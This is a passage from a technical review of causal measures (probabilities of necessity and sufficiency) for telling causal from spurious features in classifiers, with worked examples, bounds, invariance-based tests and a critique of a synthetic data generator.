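Wang and Jordan mention that one could remove a dog's face from a photograph by erasing the dog or by turning its head away. An annotator would still write "dog" if the head were turned, but not if the dog were erased. To get a single answer, they average over all the ways to change the feature. They use a *functional intervention*, which Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021) define in *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* for any quantity that is a function of other variables. Puli and colleagues give the example of a patient who takes several doses of a drug. An ordinary intervention would set each dose, whereas a functional intervention sets only the total.

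For a photograph, the formula is:

P(Y=y | do(f(X)=z)) = Σ P(C=c) × P(X=x | C=c, f(X)=z) × P(Y=y | X=x)

The sum Σ runs over every design c and every possible photograph x. Reading from left to right, its terms describe a procedure:

- P(C=c) picks a design at random, with the frequencies that designs have in the whole collection.
- P(X=x | C=c, f(X)=z) picks a photograph at random from those of that design in which the feature has the value z.
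- P(Y=y | X=x) gives the chance that an annotator would write the label y on that photograph. The general formula has P(Y=y | do(X=x), C=c) here, but the two are equal because the annotator sees nothing except the photograph.

The sum averages the result over all designs and photographs. The conditional probability P(Y=y | f(X)=z) has the same form, but with P(C=c | f(X)=z) in place of P(C=c). This substitution gives extra weight to designs in which the feature is common, and the functional intervention removes this weight.

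Suppose half of the photographs in a collection come from parks and half from kitchens. Grass appears in 90% of the park photographs and in 10% of the kitchen photographs, where it shows through a window. Dogs appear in 60% of the park photographs and 20% of the kitchen photographs, and within each setting dogs and grass are independent. Annotators write "dog" on 56% of the photographs with grass and on 24% of those without. A functional intervention gives 40% with or without grass (half of 60% plus half of 20%), which correctly indicates that grass has no effect on the label.

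This procedure keeps the design and resamples everything else, rather than editing the original photograph. Wang and Jordan point out that PN and PS then depend on the random choice of photograph as well as on the example's background variables.

Necessity and sufficiency also depend on the population of photographs. For example, a dog's face is necessary if every photograph of a dog shows its face, but not if most photographs without a dog's face show dogs looking away.

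### Redundant features

Wang and Jordan's feature "has a dog's face and four legs" is sufficient but not necessary for the label, because the label stays the same if someone edits one leg out of the image.

Suppose all the photographs share one design: 40% show a dog's face and four legs, 20% show a dog's face with a leg hidden, and 40% show no dog. A functional intervention that turns off "has four legs" draws from the last two groups, rather than only erasing a leg. A third of those photographs still show a dog, so the PN is 2/3. "Has a dog's face" has a PN of 1 in the same collection, so it is the better feature, but the gap is smaller than it would be if the intervention only erased a leg.

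Wang and Jordan describe a simplified world in which dogs always have four legs. If every photograph of a dog showed all four, turning off the feature "face and four legs" would always mean drawing a photograph without a dog. The feature would then have a PN of 1, just like the face alone, and the gap between them would vanish. Their conclusion that the feature is redundant relies on a photograph of a three-legged dog, which would never be drawn under their formal definition in that world.

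A representation can also have a high PNS as a whole even when one of its features is redundant. In another of Wang and Jordan's examples, the input has three parts, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and the label is X₁ plus some noise. The representation has two features. F₁ equals X₁, and F₂ equals F₁ plus a small random error. Together they have a high PNS because they contain everything in the input that matters to the label and negligible useless information, but F₂ adds nothing useful to F₁.

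To detect this, Wang and Jordan define a *conditional PNS*, which changes one feature and holds the others at their observed values. For F₂, in an example where F₁=a, F₂=b and Y=y, it is:

P(Y(F₁=a, F₂≠b) ≠ y and Y(F₁=a, F₂=b) = y)

A yes-or-no version shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose half of the photographs show a dog's face, and exactly those photographs are labeled "dog". F₁ detects dog faces perfectly. F₂ gives the same answer as F₁ in 98% of photographs, and it errs equally often on photographs with and without a face. All the photographs again share one design.

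For a photograph in which both detectors are on, turning the pair off means sampling another photograph in which at least one is off. Only about 2% of those show a dog, so the pair has a PNS of about 0.98. The conditional PNS of F₂ given F₁ is 0, because the label never changes while F₁ stays the same. The conditional PNS of F₁ given F₂ is 1. If F₂ were an exact copy of F₁, no photograph would have one detector on and the other off, and the conditional PNS would be undefined.

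A feature can be useful even when its conditional PNS is 0. In a photograph that shows a dog's face and body, either part alone may be enough to predict the label. Each then has a conditional PNS of 0 given the other, but a representation that dropped both would lose the information needed to predict the label.

### How a proxy can pass for a cause

Because a functional intervention draws a new photograph, it can change more than the chosen feature. If dogs tend to appear with grass even among photographs of the same design, drawing a photograph with grass also makes a dog more likely. The intervention then affects the label, so grass looks like a cause.

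Changing one fact about the collection of park and kitchen photographs shows the size of the error. Dogs still appear in 60% of the park photographs, but now in 65% of those with grass and only 15% of those without. The kitchen photographs stay the same.

| Procedure | "Dog" with grass | "Dog" without grass | Apparent effect of grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare existing photographs | 60.5% | 19.5% | 41 points |
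| Functional intervention, C = park or kitchen | 42.5% | 17.5% | 25 points |
| Paint grass in or out, leaving dogs alone | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

Holding C fixed removes the part of the association that comes from the difference between parks and kitchens, but not the part that arises within parks. If C carried no information about the photograph, the functional intervention would be the same as comparing existing photographs, and the whole association would count as an effect.

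The same thing can happen with the drug. Suppose only the largest single dose affects the patient, and patients with a high total usually take at least one large dose. A functional intervention on the total would then also change the largest dose, so the total would appear to affect the patient.

Holding C fixed solves the problem when the proxy and the true cause are independent within each design. Taken literally, Wang and Jordan's graph guarantees this for features that use different pixels, because it makes all pixels independent once C is fixed. But C must then account for everything that makes pixels vary together. A dog's nose and ears appear together because there is a dog, so C would have to include the presence of the dog, and the dog's face could hardly vary once C was fixed.

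Puli and colleagues use the term *functional positivity* for the requirement that the feature still vary. Every value of the feature must be possible for every value of the common cause that occurs in the data. They discuss a similar difficulty in studies of how genetic variants affect disease. Ancestry influences both the variants and the disease, and researchers estimate it from the same variants. Researchers therefore cannot set all of a person's variants while holding ancestry fixed, but some functions of the variants may still vary among people of the same ancestry.

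C must therefore be detailed enough to separate grass from dogs but not so detailed that it determines either. Wang and Jordan acknowledge the danger of too much detail, saying that their training method, CAUSAL-REP, can miss a necessary and sufficient feature if that feature is also a source of correlation among pixels.

Chalupka and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an intervention more strictly. They divide an image's predictive information about an outcome into a causal part and a "spurious correlate", and an intervention on one must leave the other unchanged. Their test case uses images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar or both. The horizontal bar makes the outcome more likely. The vertical bar is just as strongly correlated with the outcome, but only because it accompanies a hidden variable that makes the outcome more likely. Drawing a vertical bar on an existing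 image therefore doesn't change the probability of the outcome.

This definition gives grass an effect of 0, but it requires an edit that changes nothing else important. Such an edit may not exist, for example when one feature is the average brightness of the image and the other is the presence of a shape made of the same pixels. In practice, Chalupka and colleagues search for the image most similar to the original that their network assigns to the other class, without checking whether the spurious correlate has changed. They then measure how the outcome responds and add the result to the training data. In the experiment with bars, the share of edits that failed to change the outcome fell from about 40% at first to about 6% after 20 rounds.

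People can also choose the edit themselves. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) describes two kinds of edit to pictures of cats. One removes the region with the cat and fills the gap to match the background, so that a person would no longer label the picture "cat". The other keeps the cat and replaces the background. These edits separate the cat from its surroundings, but they require somebody to know beforehand which region determines the label.

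### Labels that come before the input

All of these definitions assume that annotators produce the label by looking at the input. But a disease comes before the scan and causes the shadows on it. If Y records whether the patient has the disease, editing a shadow out of the image does not change Y. Every feature of the scan then has a PN and PS of 0, including the shadow and the metal token that reveals the hospital. Under the four-way classification, both would count as spurious, even though a doctor should use the shadow and ignore the token.

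We could instead let Y be what a radiologist would write after seeing the scan. Wang and Jordan's graph then applies, and the shadow can be sufficient or necessary for that label. But the result describes how the radiologist reads scans, including any mistakes. If the radiologist has also read the patient's notes, the graph fails again, because information outside the image influences the label. Chalupka and colleagues rule out the case where Y is the disease itself by assuming that the outcome comes after the image and is not represented in it.

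When the label causes the input, we can distinguish the shadow from the token by intervening on the disease. Curing the patient before the scan would remove the shadow but not the token. Sreekumar and Boddeti use such a model, where several label variables and some unobserved factors produce the input. Suppose old age makes a disease more likely and also shows on the scan. If we intervene to assign the disease regardless of age, a representation of the disease that still varies with age contains spurious information.

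The direction of causation also affects training. Veitch and colleagues show that a model whose predictions should ignore part of the input needs a different training penalty depending on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. The guarantees for new data also differ.

### Causing the label and causing the prediction

Moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather, but as Chalupka and colleagues note, seeing a particular reading may cause somebody to pack an umbrella. A classifier's prediction is like the decision to pack the umbrella, because it depends on the features the classifier extracts from the image, whether or not those features cause the true label.

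A hypothetical dog classifier has learned to use faces and grass but cannot recognise a dog from behind. Its photographs also have a date stamp in one corner, which it does not use.

| Feature of the photograph | Causes the annotator's label | Causes the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A dog's face | Yes | Yes |
| A clear view of a dog from behind | Yes | No |
| Grass | No | Yes |
| The date stamp | No | No |

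Removing either the face or the grass can change the prediction, so we can't distinguish the two by testing only the model. Testing only the annotator shows that the view from behind matters, but not that the model ignores it. The network that classified stars and moons by position made both kinds of error, since it used position, which did not cause the label, and ignored shape, which did.

Explanation methods usually explain the model's prediction, even when they use Pearl's terms. Predictions are easier to study in one respect, because we can run a model on any input. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat the trained model itself as the causal system, so they don't need to infer unobserved counterfactual labels. They still have to choose which altered inputs to give the model.

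The simplest intervention changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, do this for models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. Their necessity score is the share of changes to a feature that alter the model's output. For sufficiency, they take examples whose output differs from the target, give them the feature's value from a reference example, and measure the share that switch to the target output. Features that the popular explanation tools LIME and SHAP ranked as important did not always rank as high on these scores. The method assumes that features are independent, so it may test combinations that never occur underground.

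Chen and colleagues draw whole inputs from the data. They look for a region of inputs and a region of outputs such that the model's output falls in the output region when, and only when, its input falls in the input region. They define the PNS as the probability that a random input from inside the input region gives an output in the output region, multiplied by the probability that a random input from outside the input region gives an output outside the output region. Their method found regions with a PNS of 0.988 on test data for a model that predicts whether mushrooms are poisonous, but only 0.750 for a model of credit risk.

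Proxies can score well under this definition. Suppose a model judges mushrooms only by smell, and cap colour correctly indicates smell for 95% of mushrooms of each colour. A region defined by colour alone would have a PNS of about 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95), although the model ignores colour. When finding regions, Chen and colleagues guard against this by combining the selected features of one example with the remaining features of another. Colour then varies separately from smell, and the same region scores 0.

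In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) study models that classify time-series recordings. They select part of a recording and replace either that part or the rest with random values based on the training data. The selected part is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest is replaced, and necessary if the prediction changes when the part itself is replaced. In one example, a model diagnoses heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart. A raised segment in some signals often occurs together with a lowered segment in others, and either alone may preserve the diagnosis. But if the model relies mainly on the raised segment, only replacing that segment changes the prediction.

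In a recording from an epilepsy dataset, an older method called TimeX selected a part that was enough to preserve the model's prediction. Removing that part lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, so the rest of the recording was enough too. Removing the part that Ma and colleagues' method selected lowered confidence by 0.740. This is a single example, but it shows that a part can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary.

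Random replacements can create recordings that no patient would produce. To find the necessary parts, Ma and colleagues therefore train a second model to describe each recording with a small set of underlying factors. They change one factor, let the change affect later factors, and convert the result back into a recording. The new recording should look more realistic, but several factors change at once, as with a functional intervention. The result also depends on whether the second model has learned the right connections between the factors.

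Even with a perfect edit, PN and PS may not show which route produced a decision, as with Pearl's lamp and its two switches. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. It would also have rejected a man with her score or a woman with a better one. According to Urbaniak and colleagues, PN and PS assign comparable responsibility to her credit score and her gender, even though the bank never looked at her score. To identify gender as the cause, they hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check.

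We can also change a feature inside the network without changing the input. Suppose one number in the representation is 1 when the network detects grass and 0 otherwise. We take photographs in which this number is 1 and the prediction is "dog", set the number to 0, leave the rest of the representation unchanged and recompute the prediction. The share of predictions that change is the number's probability of necessity (PN) for the prediction "dog". To find its probability of sufficiency (PS), we take photographs in which the number is 0 and the prediction is not "dog", set the number to 1 and measure the share of predictions that become "dog". Researchers call removing an internal feature *ablation* and adding one *steering*.

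The number is a separate step in the network's computation, and later steps take it as an input, so we don't need a functional intervention here. Suppose the network predicts "dog" whenever its number for grass or its number for a face is 1. Grass is then sufficient but unnecessary for the prediction. If the network stores the face in two numbers and either is enough, removing one doesn't change the prediction, so we have to remove both to see that the network uses faces.

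Changing the number for a face or for grass in the learned representation doesn't change the photograph, so the annotator's label stays the same. To find out which of the two features causes the label, we have to change the photograph and ask the annotator to label it again.

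## Telling the four kinds apart from data

Editing an example and labelling it again is the most direct way to find out what kind of feature we have, because it reveals both of the labels that PN and PS compare. For example, an annotator can label a film review with the word "not" and then label it again without that word. In medicine, nobody can see both outcomes, because a patient either takes a drug or doesn't. When editing is impossible or too expensive, researchers have to work from how often features and labels occur together, which requires assumptions that may be false.

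### Editing examples and relabelling them

To estimate PN, we randomly sample examples that have both the feature and the label, remove the feature from each, ask annotators to label the results, and calculate the share that lose the label. To estimate PS, we sample examples that have neither, add the feature, and calculate the share that gain the label. High scores on both tests indicate a sufficient and necessary cause (SN). A high PS with a low PN indicates a sufficient but unnecessary cause (SF), and a high PN with a low PS indicates a necessary but insufficient one (NC). Scores near zero on both indicate a spurious feature (SP), unless the feature is one of several causes that always occur together.

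Annotators sometimes label the same example differently on a second reading, so the sample needs unedited control copies to measure this error. If annotators change their labels on 5% of the unedited copies, even a feature with no effect will appear to have a PN of about 0.05.

Joshi and colleagues automate the editing for text. They hide the word they want to test and let RoBERTa-large, a language model trained to fill gaps, propose a different word that fits the context. A person then labels the new text. They applied this to natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words had a PN of 0.8, word overlap between the sentences had a PN of 0.7, and punctuation had a PN of 0. With 20 examples per feature, a measured value of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.58 to 0.92,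 and a measured 0 with a true value of up to about 0.16. These ranges don't overlap, so the test could distinguish negation from punctuation.

The result also depends on which replacements the language model proposes. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor". The second sentence no longer follows if "actor" is changed to "teacher" or "paid" to "liked", but it still follows if "The actor" is changed to "An actor". If the model often proposed synonyms, word overlap would get a lower PN. Replacing "not" with "never" would remove the word but keep the negation.

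A feature's average effect over many examples can hide large differences between contexts. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which a woman is happy, followed by one in which she angrily remarks that something "will not work". Removing "not" leaves the contradiction in place, because "angrily" is enough to contradict the first sentence. Conversely, a film's title usually has no effect on a review's verdict, but it does in a review that compares another film to *Titanic*.

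Joshi and colleagues list the cost of human labelling as a limitation. Edits can also introduce new features that themselves affect the label, so someone has to check the edits. When the label existed before the input, as a disease exists before the scan, editing the input can't change the label.

### Estimates that need two assumptions

Without edits, we see only one of each example's two labels. Every example nevertheless belongs to one of four types, according to the label it would have with and without the feature:

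| Type | Label with the feature | Label without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 1 | 0 |
| Always labelled | 1 | 1 |
| Never labelled | 0 | 0 |
| Contrary | 0 | 1 |

PNS is the share of responsive examples. We can estimate it from frequencies if we know enough about the other types. Write f for "the feature is present" and y for "the label is present". If every example had the feature, the responsive and always-labelled examples would have the label. If none had it, the always-labelled and contrary examples would. Subtracting one share from the other cancels the always-labelled examples:

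P(y | do(f)) − P(y | do(not f)) = responsive share − contrary share

Monotonicity means that there are no contrary examples, so the difference equals PNS. Exogeneity means that observed frequencies equal interventional ones, so we can drop the "do":

PNS = P(y | f) − P(y | not f)

Together, the two assumptions also imply that each type is equally common among examples with and without the feature. An example with both the feature and the label must be responsive or always labelled, and the two types make up a share P(y | f) of the examples with the feature. PN is the responsive part of that share. An example with neither must be responsive or never labelled, which gives PS in the same way:

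PN = PNS / P(y | f)

PS = PNS / P(not y | not f)

Suppose 80% of examples with a feature have the label, compared with 30% of those without it. PNS is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, PN is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and PS is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714.

Jin Tian and Pearl proved these formulas in 2000. Epidemiologists already used the same expressions and called the one for PN, for example, the "attributable fraction". Tian and Pearl consider the name misleading, because the expression contains only observed frequencies and can't be interpreted causally unless both assumptions hold.

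Exogeneity rules out common causes of the feature and the label, as well as features that the label causes. The marker Z violates it because Z is a copy of the label, correct in 90% of examples. If half of all examples have the label, then P(y | Z=1) is 0.9 and P(y | Z=0) is 0.1. The formulas then give a PNS of 0.8 and a PN and PS of 0.89 each, which would classify Z as a sufficient and necessary cause, although it is purely spurious and all three values are really 0.

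Monotonicity fails whenever a feature produces the label in some contexts and removes it in others. The word "not" can do this, because its effect can reverse in a sentence that already contains a negation. In the synthetic task by Joshi and colleagues, adding the symbol 2 later in a sequence reverses the label. If half of the sequences have the label before the 2 is added, half also have it afterwards, so the formulas give 0 for PNS, PN and PS. The true values are 0.5 for PNS and 1 for both PN and PS. Using the formulas would therefore misclassify a cause as a spurious feature.

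Researchers can check both assumptions to some extent if they have experimental data. Exogeneity holds if the observed and interventional frequencies match. Monotonicity implies that

P(y | do(f)) ≥ P(y) ≥ P(y | do(not f))

A violation of these inequalities rules out monotonicity, but monotonicity can also fail without one. In the task with the symbol 2, all three quantities are 0.5, so the inequalities hold even though adding the feature removes the label from half of the sequences. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) extends the test to labels that involve chance, as when annotators disagree about an ambiguous photograph. Monotonicity then means that adding the feature never lowers an example's probability of having the label, and the same inequalities follow.

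### When the data allow only a range

If we assume exogeneity but not monotonicity, the frequencies no longer determine PNS, though they still limit it. Tian and Pearl derived the narrowest limits that the data support:

- PNS is at least P(y | f) − P(y | not f), or 0 if that is negative.
- PNS is at most P(y | f) or P(not y | not f), whichever is smaller.
- Dividing both limits by P(y | f) gives the limits for PN.
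- Dividing both limits by P(not y | not f) gives the limits for PS.

The upper limit holds because a responsive example has the label when it has the feature and lacks the label when it lacks the feature. Responsive examples therefore can't outnumber the examples that meet the first condition or those that meet the second.

With the frequencies of 80% and 30%, PNS lies between 0.5 and 0.7, PN between 0.625 and 0.875, and PS between 0.714 and 1. Three very different populations would produce those frequencies:

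| Responsive | Always labelled | Never labelled | Contrary | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0.875 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.8, the feature is neither necessary nor sufficient in the first population, sufficient but unnecessary in the second, and both necessary and sufficient in the third. A larger sample from the same source would not help us choose between the three populations.

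The range for PNS is narrower for features that are close to strictly necessary or strictly sufficient. When the label is more common with the feature than without it, the range's width is the smaller of P(y | not f) and P(not y | f). This width is zero if the label never occurs without the feature or always occurs with it, so exogeneity alone is enough to identify a strictly necessary or strictly sufficient cause. Monotonicity matters mainly for features with many exceptions.

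Using other measured variables can also narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose the examples above fall into two equally large groups, and the feature is equally common in both. In the first group, the label occurs in 100% of examples with the feature and 60% of those without it. In the second, the figures are 60% and 0%. The overall frequencies are still 80% and 30%, but PNS is exactly 0.4 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so it is exactly 0.5 overall. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) obtains tighter limits from partial knowledge of the causal graph.

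### Combining observation with experiment

Without exogeneity, observational data alone are compatible with any PN and any PS from 0 to 1. Experimental frequencies alone have the same limitation, because they don't show which examples had the feature and the label to begin with. Tian and Pearl proved that the two sources together can narrow the range:

- PN is at least [P(y) − P(y | do(not f))] / P(f, y) and at most [P(not y | do(not f)) − P(not f, not y)] / P(f, y).
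- PS is at least [P(y | do(f)) − P(y)] / P(not f, not y) and at most [P(y | do(f)) − P(f, y)] / P(not f, not y).

A limit below 0 counts as 0, and a limit above 1 counts as 1. If monotonicity also holds, PN and PS equal their lower limits.

Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented data about a drug. In a randomised experiment, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it. Among patients who choose for themselves whether to take it, 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users die, and half of the patients are users. Non-users who die therefore make up 1.4% of all patients, which is also the share that would die if nobody took the drug. Every patient who would die without the drug must then be a non-user. All the users who died would therefore have survived without it, so PN is 1. Applying the formula for PN to the experimental frequencies alone gives only 0.125.

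Data of both kinds can also leave a lot of uncertainty. In the collection of park and kitchen photographs, grass has no effect on the label. Half of the photographs show grass, and annotators write "dog" on 56% of those and 24% of the rest. Suppose an editor adds grass to every photograph and then removes it from every photograph. Annotators write "dog" on 40% of the photographs in both cases, but the editor records only the totals.

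| Evidence about grass | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 0 to 0.66 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Observed frequencies, wrongly assuming exogeneity and monotonicity | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Observed frequencies and experimental totals | 0 to 0.34 | 0 to 0.79 | 0 to 0.32 |
| The same data, with monotonicity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both labels for each photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment finds no average effect, but PN could be as high as 0.79, because grass might produce the label in some photographs and remove it in as many others. We can rule this out by assuming monotonicity, or by observation if we keep the two labels for each photograph paired, which requires no extra labelling.

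Shu and Li (2026) point out in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that observational data add nothing to a perfect experiment if exogeneity holds. Such data help only when the examples that have the feature would respond differently from the others. Shu and Li also prove exact limits for features and labels with more than two values, such as star ratings. The older general method finds the limits by solving an optimisation problem with one unknown for each combination of response type and observed feature value. There are 15,625 unknowns when the feature and label each have five possible values, and 100 billion when each has ten. Shu and Li replace the optimisation with a formula.

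The limits can also be hard to estimate for small groups of examples, because each group needs enough experimental and observational data. Wang and Li trained models to predict the limits on PNS for small groups from the limits for larger ones. They simulated 50 million experimental and 50 million observational records with 15 observed yes-or-no characteristics, which define 32,768 groups. Only about 2,000 groups had at least 1,300 records of each kind. A small neural network trained on those groups predicted the limits for all the groups with an average error of about 0.02.

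*Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needed far less data. It used ten characteristics and trained a network not only on fully specified groups but also on the much larger number of broader groups that leave some characteristics unspecified. With 100,000 to 200,000 simulated records, the average error was about 0.03, roughly 80% lower than from applying the formulas directly to each group. For one rare type of patient, the true limits on the PNS of a treatment were 0.22 and 0.27. The few available records gave exactly 1 for both, while the network predicted 0.20 and 0.29.

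These methods predict limits on PNS, so even a perfect prediction can leave a wide range of possible values. They also require an experiment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the true limits are generally unavailable for real data, so nobody can check the predictions directly.

### Comparing environments

Datasets from several hospitals, countries or periods provide another kind of evidence. If the same mechanism produces the label in all of them, the label should depend on its causes in the same way in each dataset, but its association with a spurious feature may change.

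A single cause can fail this test when the other causes change. Suppose A is present in half of all examples, and an independent feature B is present in 50% of examples in one environment and 10% in another. Z copies the label, correctly in 90% of examples in the first environment and 60% in the second. For Z, the label Y follows the rule Y = A.

| Feature and rule | Kind | Label rate with the feature | Label rate without the feature |
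|---|---|---|---|
| A, when Y = A | SN | 100% in both | 0% in both |
| A, when Y = A or B | SF | 100% in both | 50%, then 10% |
| A, when Y = A and B | NC | 50%, then 10% | 0% in both |
| Z | SP | 90%, then 60% | 10%, then 40% |

In these pure cases, sufficient and necessary causes differ in which rate stays fixed. Real features have exceptions, so both rates can change even for a cause, as they do for Z.

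Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, therefore test sets of features. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, fits a model to every possible set and keeps those whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The true set of causes is among them with high probability, so a feature that belongs to every surviving set is very likely a cause. Under the "or" rule, {A, B} survives because A and B together determine the label. {A, B, Z} survives because Z adds nothing once A and B are known. {B} also survives, because the label rate is 100% with B and 50% without it in both environments. B is the only feature in all three sets, so the method reports B and misses A. If A also became rarer, say from 50% to 20%, {B} would fail the test and the method would report both causes.

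No set survives if nobody has measured B. If the environments don't differ, every set survives, including the empty one, so the method reports no causes. The number of sets is another obstacle, since 20 features give more than a million. The method also doesn't separate the three causal kinds, because it reports the same features under the "or" rule as under the "and" rule.

*Invariant risk minimization*, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids the search by applying the same idea during training. It looks for a representation for which the same classifier is best in every environment. In its practical form, it adds a penalty to the training error that grows when rescaling the classifier's output would reduce the error in any environment. Relying on Z would incur this penalty, because the best classifier should give Z more weight in the first environment than in the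 second.

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test for trained models. They choose one environment as a reference. For each feature and each other environment, they replace the feature's values with values drawn at random from the reference environment and measure the average change in the model's predictions. The *normalised sensitivity ratio* is the variance of these changes across environments divided by the square of their mean. Changes of 2 and 2 give a ratio of 0, while changes of 1 and 3 give 0.25. A ratio of 0 is supposed to indicate a cause, and a positive ratio a spurious feature.

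Vlontzos and colleagues prove that this works for linear models. Their proof requires at least three environments, at unequal distances from the reference, and only the spurious features may differ in distribution between environments. They acknowledge that the method can misclassify causes as spurious when the causes themselves shift. For example, age may be a cause of a disease, but it would get a positive ratio if some hospitals had older patients than others.

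The proof also reveals a more basic problem, which is that in a linear model a feature's weight cancels out of the ratio and the label never enters it. The ratio therefore measures only how the feature's own distribution varies between environments. It can identify causes only if we already know that causes are the features that stay stable.

The method separated the two groups perfectly in simulations that met its conditions, but it did little better than chance on real data. In bicycle rental data, Vlontzos and colleagues counted eight of twelve features as causes. Among the seven features that the best versions ranked highest, the reported share of causes was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for a random ranking. One of the eight causes was temperature, whose average differed by 6 to 9°C between environments, which violated the method's main assumption. On wine-quality data, the share was between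 0.50 and 0.57, compared with 0.55 for a random ranking.

### Features that never vary separately

Photographs and texts create a further problem for every test that relies on existing examples. Suppose two pixels, X₁ and X₂, are equal in every photograph in a collection. The predictions X₁, X₂ and 2X₁ − X₂ are then identical for all of them. If somebody made a photograph with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, the predictions would be 1, 0 and 2. We can't tell from the collection which is right, and adding more photographs in which the two pixels are equal would not help.

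Wang and Jordan argue that real images and texts often occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel or word combinations, because a few underlying factors determine thousands of pixels or words. The data determine P(Y | X) only within that part. A network can therefore adopt a rule based on a spurious feature without making any additional errors on such data.

If grass and dogs' faces always appeared together, the formulas for PN and PS would give them the same values. Invariant causal prediction couldn't separate them either, unless one appeared without the other in at least one environment. A major advantage of direct edits over these tests is that an editor can produce the missing photographs, of a dog on a carpet and a lawn without a dog, and an annotator can label them.

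Wang and Jordan state three conditions under which observational data do determine the effect of a functional intervention on a representation:

- *Pinpointability*: it must be possible to work out the design C, the common cause of the pixels, from the photograph itself.
- *Positivity*: whatever the value of C, the pixels that the representation uses must still be able to take all the values they take in the collection.
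- *Observability*: every combination of values of those pixels must be possible.

If the conditions hold, the difference between the two interventional frequencies is a lower bound on PNS, and under monotonicity it equals PNS. A high bound is evidence of a sufficient and necessary cause, but without monotonicity a low bound is only weak evidence against one, as in the task with the symbol 2.

To check pinpointability, Wang and Jordan fit a statistical model that explains the pixels by a few hidden factors. In a simulation with 1,000 images of five strongly correlated pixels, they concluded that the condition held because the variance of the estimated factor was below 0.01 for every image, a threshold they describe as subjective. They note that positivity is more likely to hold when the representation uses only a few pixels that are far apart. The features people most want to test, such as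 a dog's face, consist of many neighbouring pixels that vary together, so the guarantee is least likely to apply to them.

### What each test can separate

The table assumes that the features vary separately in the data or that an editor can make them do so.

| Test | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and relabelling the same examples | All four kinds, if each edit changes only the intended feature | SP features from causes that have no effect on their own; any kinds if the label came before the input |
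| Observed frequencies with exogeneity and monotonicity | All four kinds | Causes from SP features if exogeneity is false; SP features from causes with opposing effects if monotonicity is false |
| Observed frequencies with exogeneity alone | Strictly sufficient or necessary causes from other features | The causal kinds when the ranges are wide; SP features from causes whose effects cancel out |
| Observed frequencies and experimental totals | Features with an average effect from SP features | The causal kinds when the ranges are wide; SP features from causes whose effects cancel out |
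| Invariant causal prediction | Causes from SP features, if the environments differ enough | SN, SF and NC causes from one another |
| Invariant risk minimization | Features with a stable relation to the label from those with a changing one | SN, SF and NC causes from one another; causes from SP features with a stable relation to the label |
| Normalised sensitivity ratio | Features with a stable distribution from those with a shifting one | Causes from SP features if both shift or both are stable; SN, SF and NC causes from one another |

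## Synthetic datasets that contain each kind of feature

Nobody knows the true PN and PS of most features in real photographs and texts, so it is hard to check whether a test or training method has correctly identified each feature's kind. Researchers therefore write *generators*, small programs that produce artificial examples by a known rule. Yang and colleagues wrote one that was meant to contain all four kinds of feature, and two later papers reuse it. However, the names of its "sufficient" and "necessary" features are swapped, and only one of its four features affects the label.

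### The generator of Yang and colleagues

Write coin(p) for a random draw that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The program makes each example as follows:

- sn = coin(0.5). This is the sufficient and necessary cause.
- y = sn XOR coin(0.15). XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ, so the label y is a copy of sn that the program flips in 15% of examples.
- sf = 1 if sn = 1, and sf = coin(0.1) if sn = 0. Yang and colleagues call this feature sufficient but unnecessary.
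- nc = sn × coin(0.9). They call this one necessary but insufficient.
- sp = s × sn + (1 − s) × Gaussian noise, in five dimensions. This is the spurious feature, and s sets the strength of its link to sn. Yang and colleagues use s = 0.1 and s = 0.7.

The model's input is 20 numbers computed from these values. The program writes sn, sf and nc five times each, puts them next to the five values of sp, and adds a little more noise to all 20 numbers. It then transforms each noisy number t. In the printed formula, t becomes (t − 0.5)² if t is positive and 0 otherwise, and a sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The appendix also defines a function for negative values of t, but the final formula does not use it. Yang and colleagues generate 20,000 examples for training and 500 for evaluation.

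The squaring removes part of the information. A t of 0.2 and a t of 0.8 both become 0.09, so a feature of 0 with noise of +0.2 gives the same number as a feature of 1 with noise of −0.2. The feature can be identified from the number only when the noise pushes t below 0 or above 1, which happens about half the time. If the noise differs between the five copies, all five are ambiguous in about 3% of examples (1 in 32).

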